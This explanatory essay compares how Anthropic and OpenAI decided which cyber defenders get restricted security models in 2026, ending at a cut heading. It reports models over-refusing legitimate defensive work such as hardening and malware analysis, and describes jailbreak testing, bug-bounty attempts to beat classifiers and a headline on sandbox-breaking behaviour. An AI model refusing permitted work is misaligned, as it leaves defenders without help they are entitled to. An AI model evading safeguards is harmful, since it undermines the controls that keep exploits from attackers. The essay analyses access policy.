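# Who should decide which defenders get powerful cybersecurity AI: central selection or distributed verification

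## What is restricted, and the two principles for sharing it

Large language models can find flaws in software and write the fixes. A flaw that an attacker could use to break in or cause damage is called a vulnerability. The skill of finding vulnerabilities is dual-use, meaning that it serves attack as well as defence. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, began to withhold the full capabilities of their best models from the general public and share them with defenders, the people and organisations that legitimately protect systems. Defenders range from large software companies to town water utilities and volunteers who maintain free programs. The dispute is over whether a company or government should pick the defenders by its own judgement, or whether access should go to anyone who passes published checks.

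### The same work for defender and attacker

Suppose a program copies a message from the network into a fixed block of memory without checking its length. A message that is too long spills into the neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully can make the machine run commands. A model working for a defender reads the code and flags the missing check. It then has to confirm that the flaw is real, because many apparent flaws are harmless or beyond an outsider's reach. The most convincing confirmation is a message that crashes the program. The model then writes a patch, here a line or two that rejects overlong messages, and runs the program's tests to check that nothing else broke. OpenAI's tool Codex Security works in roughly this order. By April 2026 it had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's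 *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

If someone has already broken in, the work is closer to detection. The model reads the logs, which record who connected and what ran, and takes apart any malicious program the intruder left behind. It then puts the events in order and identifies which machine was compromised first, which passwords the intruder took, and where a way back in may remain. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also lists penetration testing, in which defenders simulate an attack on a system to learn how it would fail, and rewriting old code in languages that prevent memory errors like the one above.

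Attackers can also use nearly all of this. They search for the missing check in the same way defenders do, and the message that crashes the program is an exploit, or most of one. Even a finished patch can help them, because they can compare the old version with the new, see what changed and attack machines that have not yet been updated. A person who asks how a piece of malware avoids detection may be trying to remove it from a hospital's computers or to improve it. Telling defensive requests from harmful ones requires knowing who owns the system and what the person will do with the answer, which the requests themselves do not show.

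OpenAI's security model, GPT-6 Cyber, shows how closely defensive and offensive uses are linked. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that work with the model uncovered 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and produced 948 exploits that raise a user's privileges on Linux. Browser makers want the list of flaws so they can fix them. The exploits also came from defensive work, but someone who stole them could use them in attacks with little further work.

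Developers usually limit what users can get from a model with safeguards that combine trained refusals, automatic filters and monitoring. These safeguards can also block legitimate defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often models refused such work, using 2,390 real examples from an American collegiate cyber defence competition. Models refused defensive requests that contained security-sensitive words at 2.72 times the rate of neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening, the routine closing of weak points, and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis. They also refused more often when users said they had authority to do the work, which suggests that any access scheme needs proof of good standing from outside the conversation.

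Some of the misfiring is avoidable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that the company describes as equal in strength to the previous model's. If the company is right, much of the earlier blocking added no protection. Better filters still cannot identify the user, however, and for the most sensitive work developers have turned to restricting who gets access. Anthropic reserved a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, for chosen partners. OpenAI produced cyber-permissive models, trained to refuse less security work, and offered them only to approved users.

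### What the models could do by late 2026

On 20 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment that found AI helps both attackers and defenders. According to GAO, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in February to run a widespread campaign, breaking into devices that had no second login check with stolen passwords. In June another attacker built a laboratory in which AI agents collected new techniques from published security research, tested them against different security products and reported the results. A company's own testing team might work in much the same way. Defenders use generative AI to detect vulnerabilities in source code and to sift large volumes of network data quickly. GAO did not say which side gains more, and noted that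 there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing offensive or defensive capability. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) found the same gap in measurement but judged that the advances are likely to favour attackers in the near term.

Controlled tests give a firmer idea of the pace. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median of 15.4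 hours and $168 a run; its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results show the restricted capability that access rules have to govern, not the help that members of the public could expect from the released model.

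Outside the laboratory, the clearest change is in the number of known flaws. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) linked the rush to patch them with outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. Attacks have risen too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers took tools that security teams had built to test their own defences and ran them on cheap open models or on models they bought access to from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. So far, the attacks that officials describe owe little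 to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict. The Zero Energy result is a reason to doubt that this will last once comparable models are freely available.

### Two principles

Under central selection, a company or government uses its own judgement to pick which defenders may use a restricted model. Under distributed verification, any defender who meets published criteria gets access. That access depends on identity checks, trust signals and the defender's later conduct.

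OpenAI gave the plainest statement of distributed verification in April 2026, when it denied that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The practical objection is that no staff can judge every hospital, utility and volunteer by hand, so OpenAI wants objective criteria and, over time, automated checks. The moral objection, that central selection is inappropriate, would stand even if the staff existed. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that the company refuses to be "in the business of picking winners and losers" (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026).

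Distributed verification takes some of its methods from banking. A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires users to prove their identity before a supplier provides a service. A trust signal is further evidence that a user is legitimate, such as an employer, a record of flaws responsibly disclosed, or a history of harmless use. Accountability means that the developer can trace a user's actions to a known person or organisation and respond. Distributed verification is therefore very different from open release. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes broad access for defenders that increases with trust and validation.

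The case for central selection starts from the fact that a few organisations maintain the operating systems, browsers and network equipment on which nearly everyone relies. When one of them repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits without needing access to the model. Anthropic used this reasoning in June 2026, when it added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 initial partners in its Project Glasswing. It estimated that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. If every additional user adds risk, it makes sense to grant access where it protects the most people.

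A short list of organisations is also easier to monitor. A developer can require each of 200 organisations to meet security standards before giving it access, learn what normal use looks like there, and telephone someone when the pattern changes. With many thousands of accounts, it must leave most of that to software, and a stolen login is harder to notice. Anthropic was also cautious because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for the general release of a model this powerful.

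This is a good argument for who should get access first, but a weaker one for limiting access to that group. A supplier's update cannot repair a utility's badly configured network or the program that a town's only engineer wrote ten years ago. The weaknesses that worry the NCSC also include forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, which are the responsibility of the organisation that left them there. Anthropic accepts this, and in the same announcement it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. OpenAI began the release of its permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In practice the two companies' approaches were more alike than their stated principles, and much of their disagreement was about how fast to widen access and by what procedure.

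### Who sets, applies and revokes

"Central" can describe any of three decisions, which different bodies can make: setting the criteria for access, applying them to each applicant, and taking access away. With a driving licence, a legislature writes the requirements, an examiner tests the driver, and a court can impose a ban. The state authorises all three, but this system is less centralised than one in which a minister gives licences to acquaintances.

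OpenAI's scheme spreads these decisions much less widely than its language suggests. OpenAI writes the criteria and decides what level of access each applicant gets. An outside firm, Persona, processes a photo of each applicant's government ID, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog in April. OpenAI can later narrow an applicant's access by applying stricter refusals and wider monitoring to accounts it judges to be higher-risk. A defender whom OpenAI turns down can try another developer, but cannot take the same evidence to a different examiner for the same model. The scheme therefore remains partly central, even if thousands of people pass verification, because one company designs, runs and enforces it.

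Either a company or a government can do the central selection. In April, government bodies that wanted to join OpenAI's programme went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), so a private company was deciding which public agencies could use the tool. A US executive order of June 2026 gave the government a role too. It introduced the term "covered frontier model" for a model above a set level of cyber capability, and "trusted partner" for an organisation chosen to receive one early. Company and government lists differ in who can challenge them. Voters and courts have some power over a government, while a company answers mainly to its customers, its owners and whatever law applies to it.

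### Three tests

Any arrangement for sharing these models can be judged by its fairness, by the concentration of control it creates and by its enforceability.

Fairness depends on whom the arrangement leaves out and whether they can appeal. Published criteria can still be unfair. A rule that requires a corporate employer or a particular identity document can exclude a volunteer maintainer just as a private list can, though the volunteer can at least read the rule and dispute it.

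Concentration of control concerns who gains power over other people's security. A body that decides which banks or power companies see their flaws first can favour its own customers or allies. It can also threaten to withdraw a tool that a defender has come to depend on. The danger grows when the same body sets the criteria for access, applies them and revokes access.

Enforceability is whether the rule keeps attackers out, and for how long. Attackers can get around a restriction with a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. In September OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through Astra's safeguards. Attackers can also use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, so its developer can't control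 who uses it. The best of these on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as the closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If that gap persists, even a perfectly enforced list would keep a given level of capability from attackers for little more than half a year. That may be enough time for a browser maker whose updates install automatically, but far too little for a utility that goes years between updates to its control software.

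## Anthropic's Project Glasswing: a company selects the defenders

Anthropic was counting on a lead of about that length when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better than earlier Claude models at finding vulnerabilities and turning them into exploits. Anthropic chose about 50 organisations to receive it and withheld it from everyone else, including its ordinary paying customers. Glasswing shows how central selection by a company works in practice and why Anthropic began to move away from it within half a year.

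### The launch and the first results

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received the model, but the announcement did not name them. Partners could use it on their own code and on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

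The company had already used the model for several weeks and found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and let a remote attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

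Outsiders could check some of this. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced the OpenBSD repair through the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quoted a comparison in which, given the same set of known Firefox flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. That difference best explains why Anthropic changed its release policy between the two models.

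By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. It had found less than a tenth as many with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

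Outsiders cannot verify the total of 10,000, because finders conventionally keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to update. Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is better evidence, because others checked part of it. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Six independent security firms reviewed 1,752 of these, with Anthropic handling a few cases. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. If partners relied on the model's own ratings, a similar confirmation rate would reduce their total to about 6,000, which is still a large number for 50 organisations to find in a few weeks.

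### Who was chosen, and by what rule

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors in which the first group had few organisations. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The US government also influenced the choice, since Anthropic consulted it over several weeks and the White House had objected to a wider list.

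Anthropic has published only an outline of its selection rule. Each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access, which is sensible because a thief could steal the model, or the flaws it finds, from a partner with poor security. The other test was how much harm an attack could do. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, citing its estimate of 100 million people at risk. Many of the new organisations were vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on. For later rounds, Anthropic promised priority to more providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

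The estimate cannot have been a strict threshold, because it applied to "most" partners, which means some organisations got in below 100 million. Anthropic did not explain how it calculated the figure. ENISA presumably joined for some other reason, since its role is to advise and coordinate, and the public does not depend on its software.

The announcements did not list the security requirements, the full criteria or most of the members. They also gave no reasons for refusals and described no way to appeal. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source, but other organisations had no published application form. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that many of them spent the two months after the launch lobbying Anthropic. A rejected water company could not tell whether its security was too weak, it had too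 few customers or its contacts were too junior. This secrecy is the programme's worst failing on the test of fairness, and Anthropic could have avoided it, since publishing the criteria would have given attackers very little help.

### The case for a head start

Anthropic's defence of the list depends on its June forecast that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If the forecast was right, and safeguards were still too weak for a general release, defenders had only the months before rivals caught up to look for flaws with such a model while most attackers lacked one.

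Willison, who was not a partner, accepted the argument. He said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but he thought the caution was justified here and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Maintainers with no stake in Anthropic's publicity partly persuaded him. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said that AI-written bug reports had changed within about a month from obvious rubbish to real findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, was spending hours a day on these reports.

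Anthropic's forecast has held up fairly well. AISI's Zero Energy results, published almost exactly six months after the forecast, show that at least one rival has passed the level Anthropic thought too dangerous to release. Open-weight models are further behind. If the lag Barry measured applied here, anyone could have April's capability by about November, though the wait may be longer because Mythos Preview was such a large jump.

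Defenders used the time well to find flaws but much less well to fix them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because most of the 90-day period still lay ahead and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But it also accepted that its reports were adding to the strain on an overloaded system. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The figures were no better in June, when Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 flaws disclosed to maintainers and 97 fixed.

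Slow repair is dangerous because the same kind of model speeds up the attacker's work. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An organisation that takes a month to install an update would be exposed for nearly all of that month. CyberScoop described a joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance and two other security bodies, which concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

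Anthropic treats patching as the bottleneck, and for open-source software this supports giving access to only a short list of organisations. If volunteers can't keep up with the vulnerability reports they already get, having a thousand more organisations scan the same projects would mostly add to the backlog. Money and help with repairs would do more good.

For code that an organisation owns, the same facts favour wider access. In spring Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that uses a publicly available model to scan a customer's code and suggest fixes. Within three weeks customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic said this was fast largely because the companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. A bank or hospital with competent engineers can do this at once. Keeping it off the list leaves its flaws in place and does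 not reduce the number of reports that volunteer maintainers receive. The only good reason to exclude such an organisation is the risk that the model would leak or that an insider would misuse it.

Six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It announced free, regular scans for open-source projects that ask for them, and a programme that sends models, engineers and threat research to the people who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks. Both are for defenders who were mostly left off the first list and who lack staff more than information about flaws.

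### Objections to a private list

Ten days after the launch, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, told Fortune that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else" and asked about the companies and countries without access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reported the interview and gave examples of this exclusion. All the companies in the initial group were American. The Bank of England had to press Anthropic on behalf of British banks, and said Anthropic had assured it that the banks would start to get access the following week. At the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, European regulators and executives said they had no access and did not know how many weaknesses the model had exposed.

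The June expansion took in organisations abroad, and repairs to shared software also help organisations that were not selected. A French hospital gains as much from a repaired version of Windows as an American one does. These repairs help banks less, because much of the software that moves their money is their own. JPMorganChase could search its systems from the first day, or earlier, while its British competitors waited for their central bank to ask. The published reasoning does not explain why JPMorganChase was the only large bank on the list.

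Bengio's main complaint, however, was about who has the authority to choose, which a better list would not resolve. He wants a public agency to oversee such decisions. Anthropic's best reply is that no such agency existed in April, that the US government did not create its own category of trusted partner until June, and that waiting for an agency would have used up the head start. This argument justifies acting alone in an emergency, but it weakens with every month that passes. Anthropic seems to have recognized this at the launch, when it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the ideal home for the work "in the medium term".

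Other critics raised commercial concerns. Axios argued that access to models had become a competitive advantage in the security industry, alongside talent, data and infrastructure, and that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their most powerful models while keeping them from people who might misuse them. Three of the launch partners, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, sell security products, and their competitors had to lobby for the access these companies already had. Anthropic also gained customers, since partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output once the credits ran out.

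It is uncertain how much the partners have gained over their rivals. In June, Axios still treated it as an open question whether they would find flaws and build products that others could not match. Private advantage is also hard to separate from public good. In one early result, the Palo Alto Networks release that followed the company's work with Mythos Preview contained more than five times the usual number of patches. This makes all its customers safer, and it also gives the company a better product to sell than a rival that could not run the same search. Selection by a public body would have had the same side effect, but the public body would not have been choosing its own customers.

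A small group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it (Fortune, 2026), so access can leak even from a list of about 50 organisations, though a short list is supposed to be easier to enforce. The more partners a developer adds, the more people it has to trust, most of whom it has never met. A developer therefore has reason to check individual users and monitor what they do, however it chooses who gets access.

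### One model in two versions

Anthropic wrote that it lacked the safeguards to release a model of this class to everyone. A week later, on 9 June, it released one, describing its safeguards as now robust enough for a general release. The public got Claude Fable 5, and Glasswing's partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with its cyber safeguards lifted.

The reversal was smaller than it looks. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic reported that the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. The company had quickly learned to release the model's other abilities while withholding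 the dangerous one. This did not contradict its earlier claim that nobody could safely give the public that ability as well.

Anthropic tested the barrier by offering rewards to outsiders who could break it. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that generally works against the safeguards. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule out such methods. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can spot them before attackers use them widely.

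This caution made Fable 5 less useful to defenders outside Glasswing. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be diverted from Fable 5. But the split also meant that central selection withheld less. Excluded companies, which in April could not use the best available model for any purpose, lacked only its security skills after June, apart from similar limits on biology. Both versions went offline within days under a US export-control order, and select organisations regained Mythos only after the government allowed it, according to Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

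In August Anthropic began sharing Mythos 5's security skills without giving users direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the risk is greatest when a user can steer a model directly, and that someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has far less to misuse. The company therefore let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, where a person must approve every patch. It also began helping security firms build the model into their products, where it runs in the background on a fixed task, and added a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security.

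This may be worth more to a small utility than a place on any list, since the utility has nobody to operate a frontier model but probably buys security software. The arrangement also strengthens the firms Anthropic picks to build the products. A utility that can reach Mythos only through a vendor depends on the decisions of both Anthropic and the vendor, and can't ask the model a question the vendor did not foresee.

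### From a list to an application form

Anthropic planned some form of verification from the start. In a note to the April launch, it promised a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose work its safeguards would block. The program was running by late May, but it lifted some restrictions only on the company's public models and did not include Mythos. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of defenders to need such tools, and it could not reach that many by picking partners one at a time, since going from 50 partners to 200 had taken two months.

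On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants in three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, are again a single model, which Anthropic offers to everyone as Fable and by application as Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current tiers as follows.

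| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, at present longer because of demand |
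| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

For the lowest tier, an independent researcher or volunteer maintainer needs a paid account, a passport or other government photo ID, perhaps a live selfie, and a description of the work. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests that it uses two-factor authentication, which must be phishing-resistant from 15 December. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos session data for 30 days to look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

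Red Team Access requires proof of competence. Security firms can show that they belong to a recognised industry body, hold a testing accreditation or have recently received public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference. This alternative is a good sign for fairness, since such requirements often favour well-known firms. Individuals cannot apply for this tier, however skilled they are. An approved security firm needs a second application to use the model for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model themselves.

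In seven months, access to Mythos-class capability widened from about 50 chosen organisations to any subscriber who can pass an identity check and give a convincing account of their work. The two lower tiers now come close to distributed verification but fall short because the criteria leave Anthropic a good deal of discretion. Meeting the listed requirements for Red Team Access does not guarantee approval. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the October version of the rules, gave some possible grounds for refusal, including a country's legal environment, the risk that a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and work done mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible concerns about diversion, but they also mean that a competent defender can be refused because of the country it works in, whatever certificates it holds.

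A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence, and keeps access to the public models in the meantime. The rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It therefore still sets the criteria, applies them and revokes access, as it did in April, although applicants can now read most of the criteria before applying.

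Central selection remains almost unchanged in the top tier, which gives the widest access. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government, and a new applicant must prove that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Glasswing's members, which Anthropic picked in April and June under criteria it never fully published, moved into this tier without fresh approval for current models, while newcomers with the same needs must go through the joint review.

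## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: defenders apply and are verified

In February 2026, OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber (now called Daybreak), a programme in which defenders apply and verify their identity in order to face fewer refusals. It started two months before Project Glasswing, for which Anthropic used a list of chosen defenders. For everyday defensive work, OpenAI's checks have largely replaced such a list, but the company still decides case by case who gets its strongest security models.

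### Safeguards for everyone, exceptions for some

In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI put safeguards on every account and relaxed them for users who gave it reason to, because a request is hard to judge by its wording alone.

The safeguards have two layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as for help stealing passwords. Classifiers outside the model screen the traffic and can block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. Basic approval relaxes the classifiers but doesn't change the model's training, so a defender whose requests the model still refuses needs a cyber-permissive model.

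OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) used a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, to show how responses differ by level of access. A request for a working exploit from an ordinary account set off a warning. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user asked it to run the attack against a live web address, it declined and offered to help check the user's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the permissive model, built the attack tool and used it to break into a test server.

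Individuals get the first of these exceptions by passing a largely automated identity check, while organisations apply on behalf of their teams. Anyone who wants a permissive model goes through further vetting, which in February was by invitation only.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan from late April 2026, proposes that users of more capable or permissive models pass stronger identity checks, make formal legal statements (attestations), commit to a baseline of security, report abuse and accept closer monitoring. If the risk rises, OpenAI can block more requests, add extra steps to an account, cut its quota, make the user log in again, move them to a lower tier or remove their access.

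The intermediate penalties matter because the activity of hospital staff fighting a break-in can resemble the intruder's. Having to log in again would delay the staff by a few minutes, while removal would take away the tool when they most needed it. The plan reserves removal for cases where OpenAI detects abuse, but it does not specify what conduct leads to each lesser penalty.

### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

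In April OpenAI began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber. This model refused fewer requests and could work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Companies ship most commercial software in compiled form. Analysts use this skill to study malware, and attackers use it to look for weaknesses in products.

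GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 at every security task. According to OpenAI, the full version, released in June, scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and says it outperforms the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra does not refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). In spring, the top tier mostly gave defenders permission to use skills that the public model already had, but it now also gives them a more skilled model, so excluded defenders lose more.

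Many defenders still faced high refusal rates in the summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August OpenAI divided access into Daybreak Blue, for ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks and exploit research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. In Red, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and the new GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test left out routine work such as code review and malware analysis, for which OpenAI designed Blue, but it shows that Red opens up the skills most useful to an attacker and that Blue hardly does.

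By late November OpenAI was running four levels of access.

| Level | Who can get it | What it adds | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | Nothing; ordinary safeguards apply | Usage policies |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Identity or business check, then review by OpenAI |
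| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6-Cyber | Separate approval and single sign-on |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations that OpenAI approves for it | OpenAI's newest specialised security model | A further approval and, by default for software connections, a list of permitted network addresses |

An individual who passes every check for Blue therefore gets no extra help from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that broke into AISI's hardest test network. OpenAI is working to relax Astra's safeguards for Blue users. Until it does, verification only makes somewhat less capable models easier for individuals to use.

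In September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). They included law enforcement and defence organisations, which could be refused under Anthropic's rules because of their line of work. The total is about ten times as many organisations as Glasswing had reached in June, but the comparison is loose because OpenAI did not break the total down between Blue and Red.

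### The case for checking instead of choosing

OpenAI argues that risk depends on the user and the use as well as the model. Withholding a model from everyone outside a short list treats a hospital's security team and an extortion gang alike. OpenAI would rather offer general models widely, with safeguards, and set finer controls on riskier capabilities based on evidence about each user. It is easier to verify who users are than what they are doing, because a company can check a passport but has to infer the use from the user's requests.

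Objective criteria should keep the choice from being arbitrary. Two hospitals with the same documents should get the same answer, whoever their directors know, which would be a clear improvement on the two months of lobbying that followed the Glasswing launch. But applicants need to be able to tell in advance whether they meet the criteria. They can check whether they have a valid identity document and a security key, but OpenAI also considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a judgement of importance much like the one Anthropic made about its partners.

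The April plan also argues for urgency: "Attackers will not wait." Criminals do not need the best model, since mid-tier ones already help them. OpenAI also expected competitors and open-source projects to catch up with the leading American companies, so restricting defenders' access would waste a temporary advantage. The NCSC's autumn findings support the point about mid-tier models.

Anthropic held much the same view of how fast others would catch up, but concluded that a short list of partners should use the lead while it lasted. Urgency alone therefore does not determine how widely to give access. It supports wide access only if the next thousand verified users would repair more than the dishonest ones among them could damage. Judging that would require figures on misuse by verified users, which OpenAI's announcements of its tiers do not include.

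### A researcher and a hospital apply

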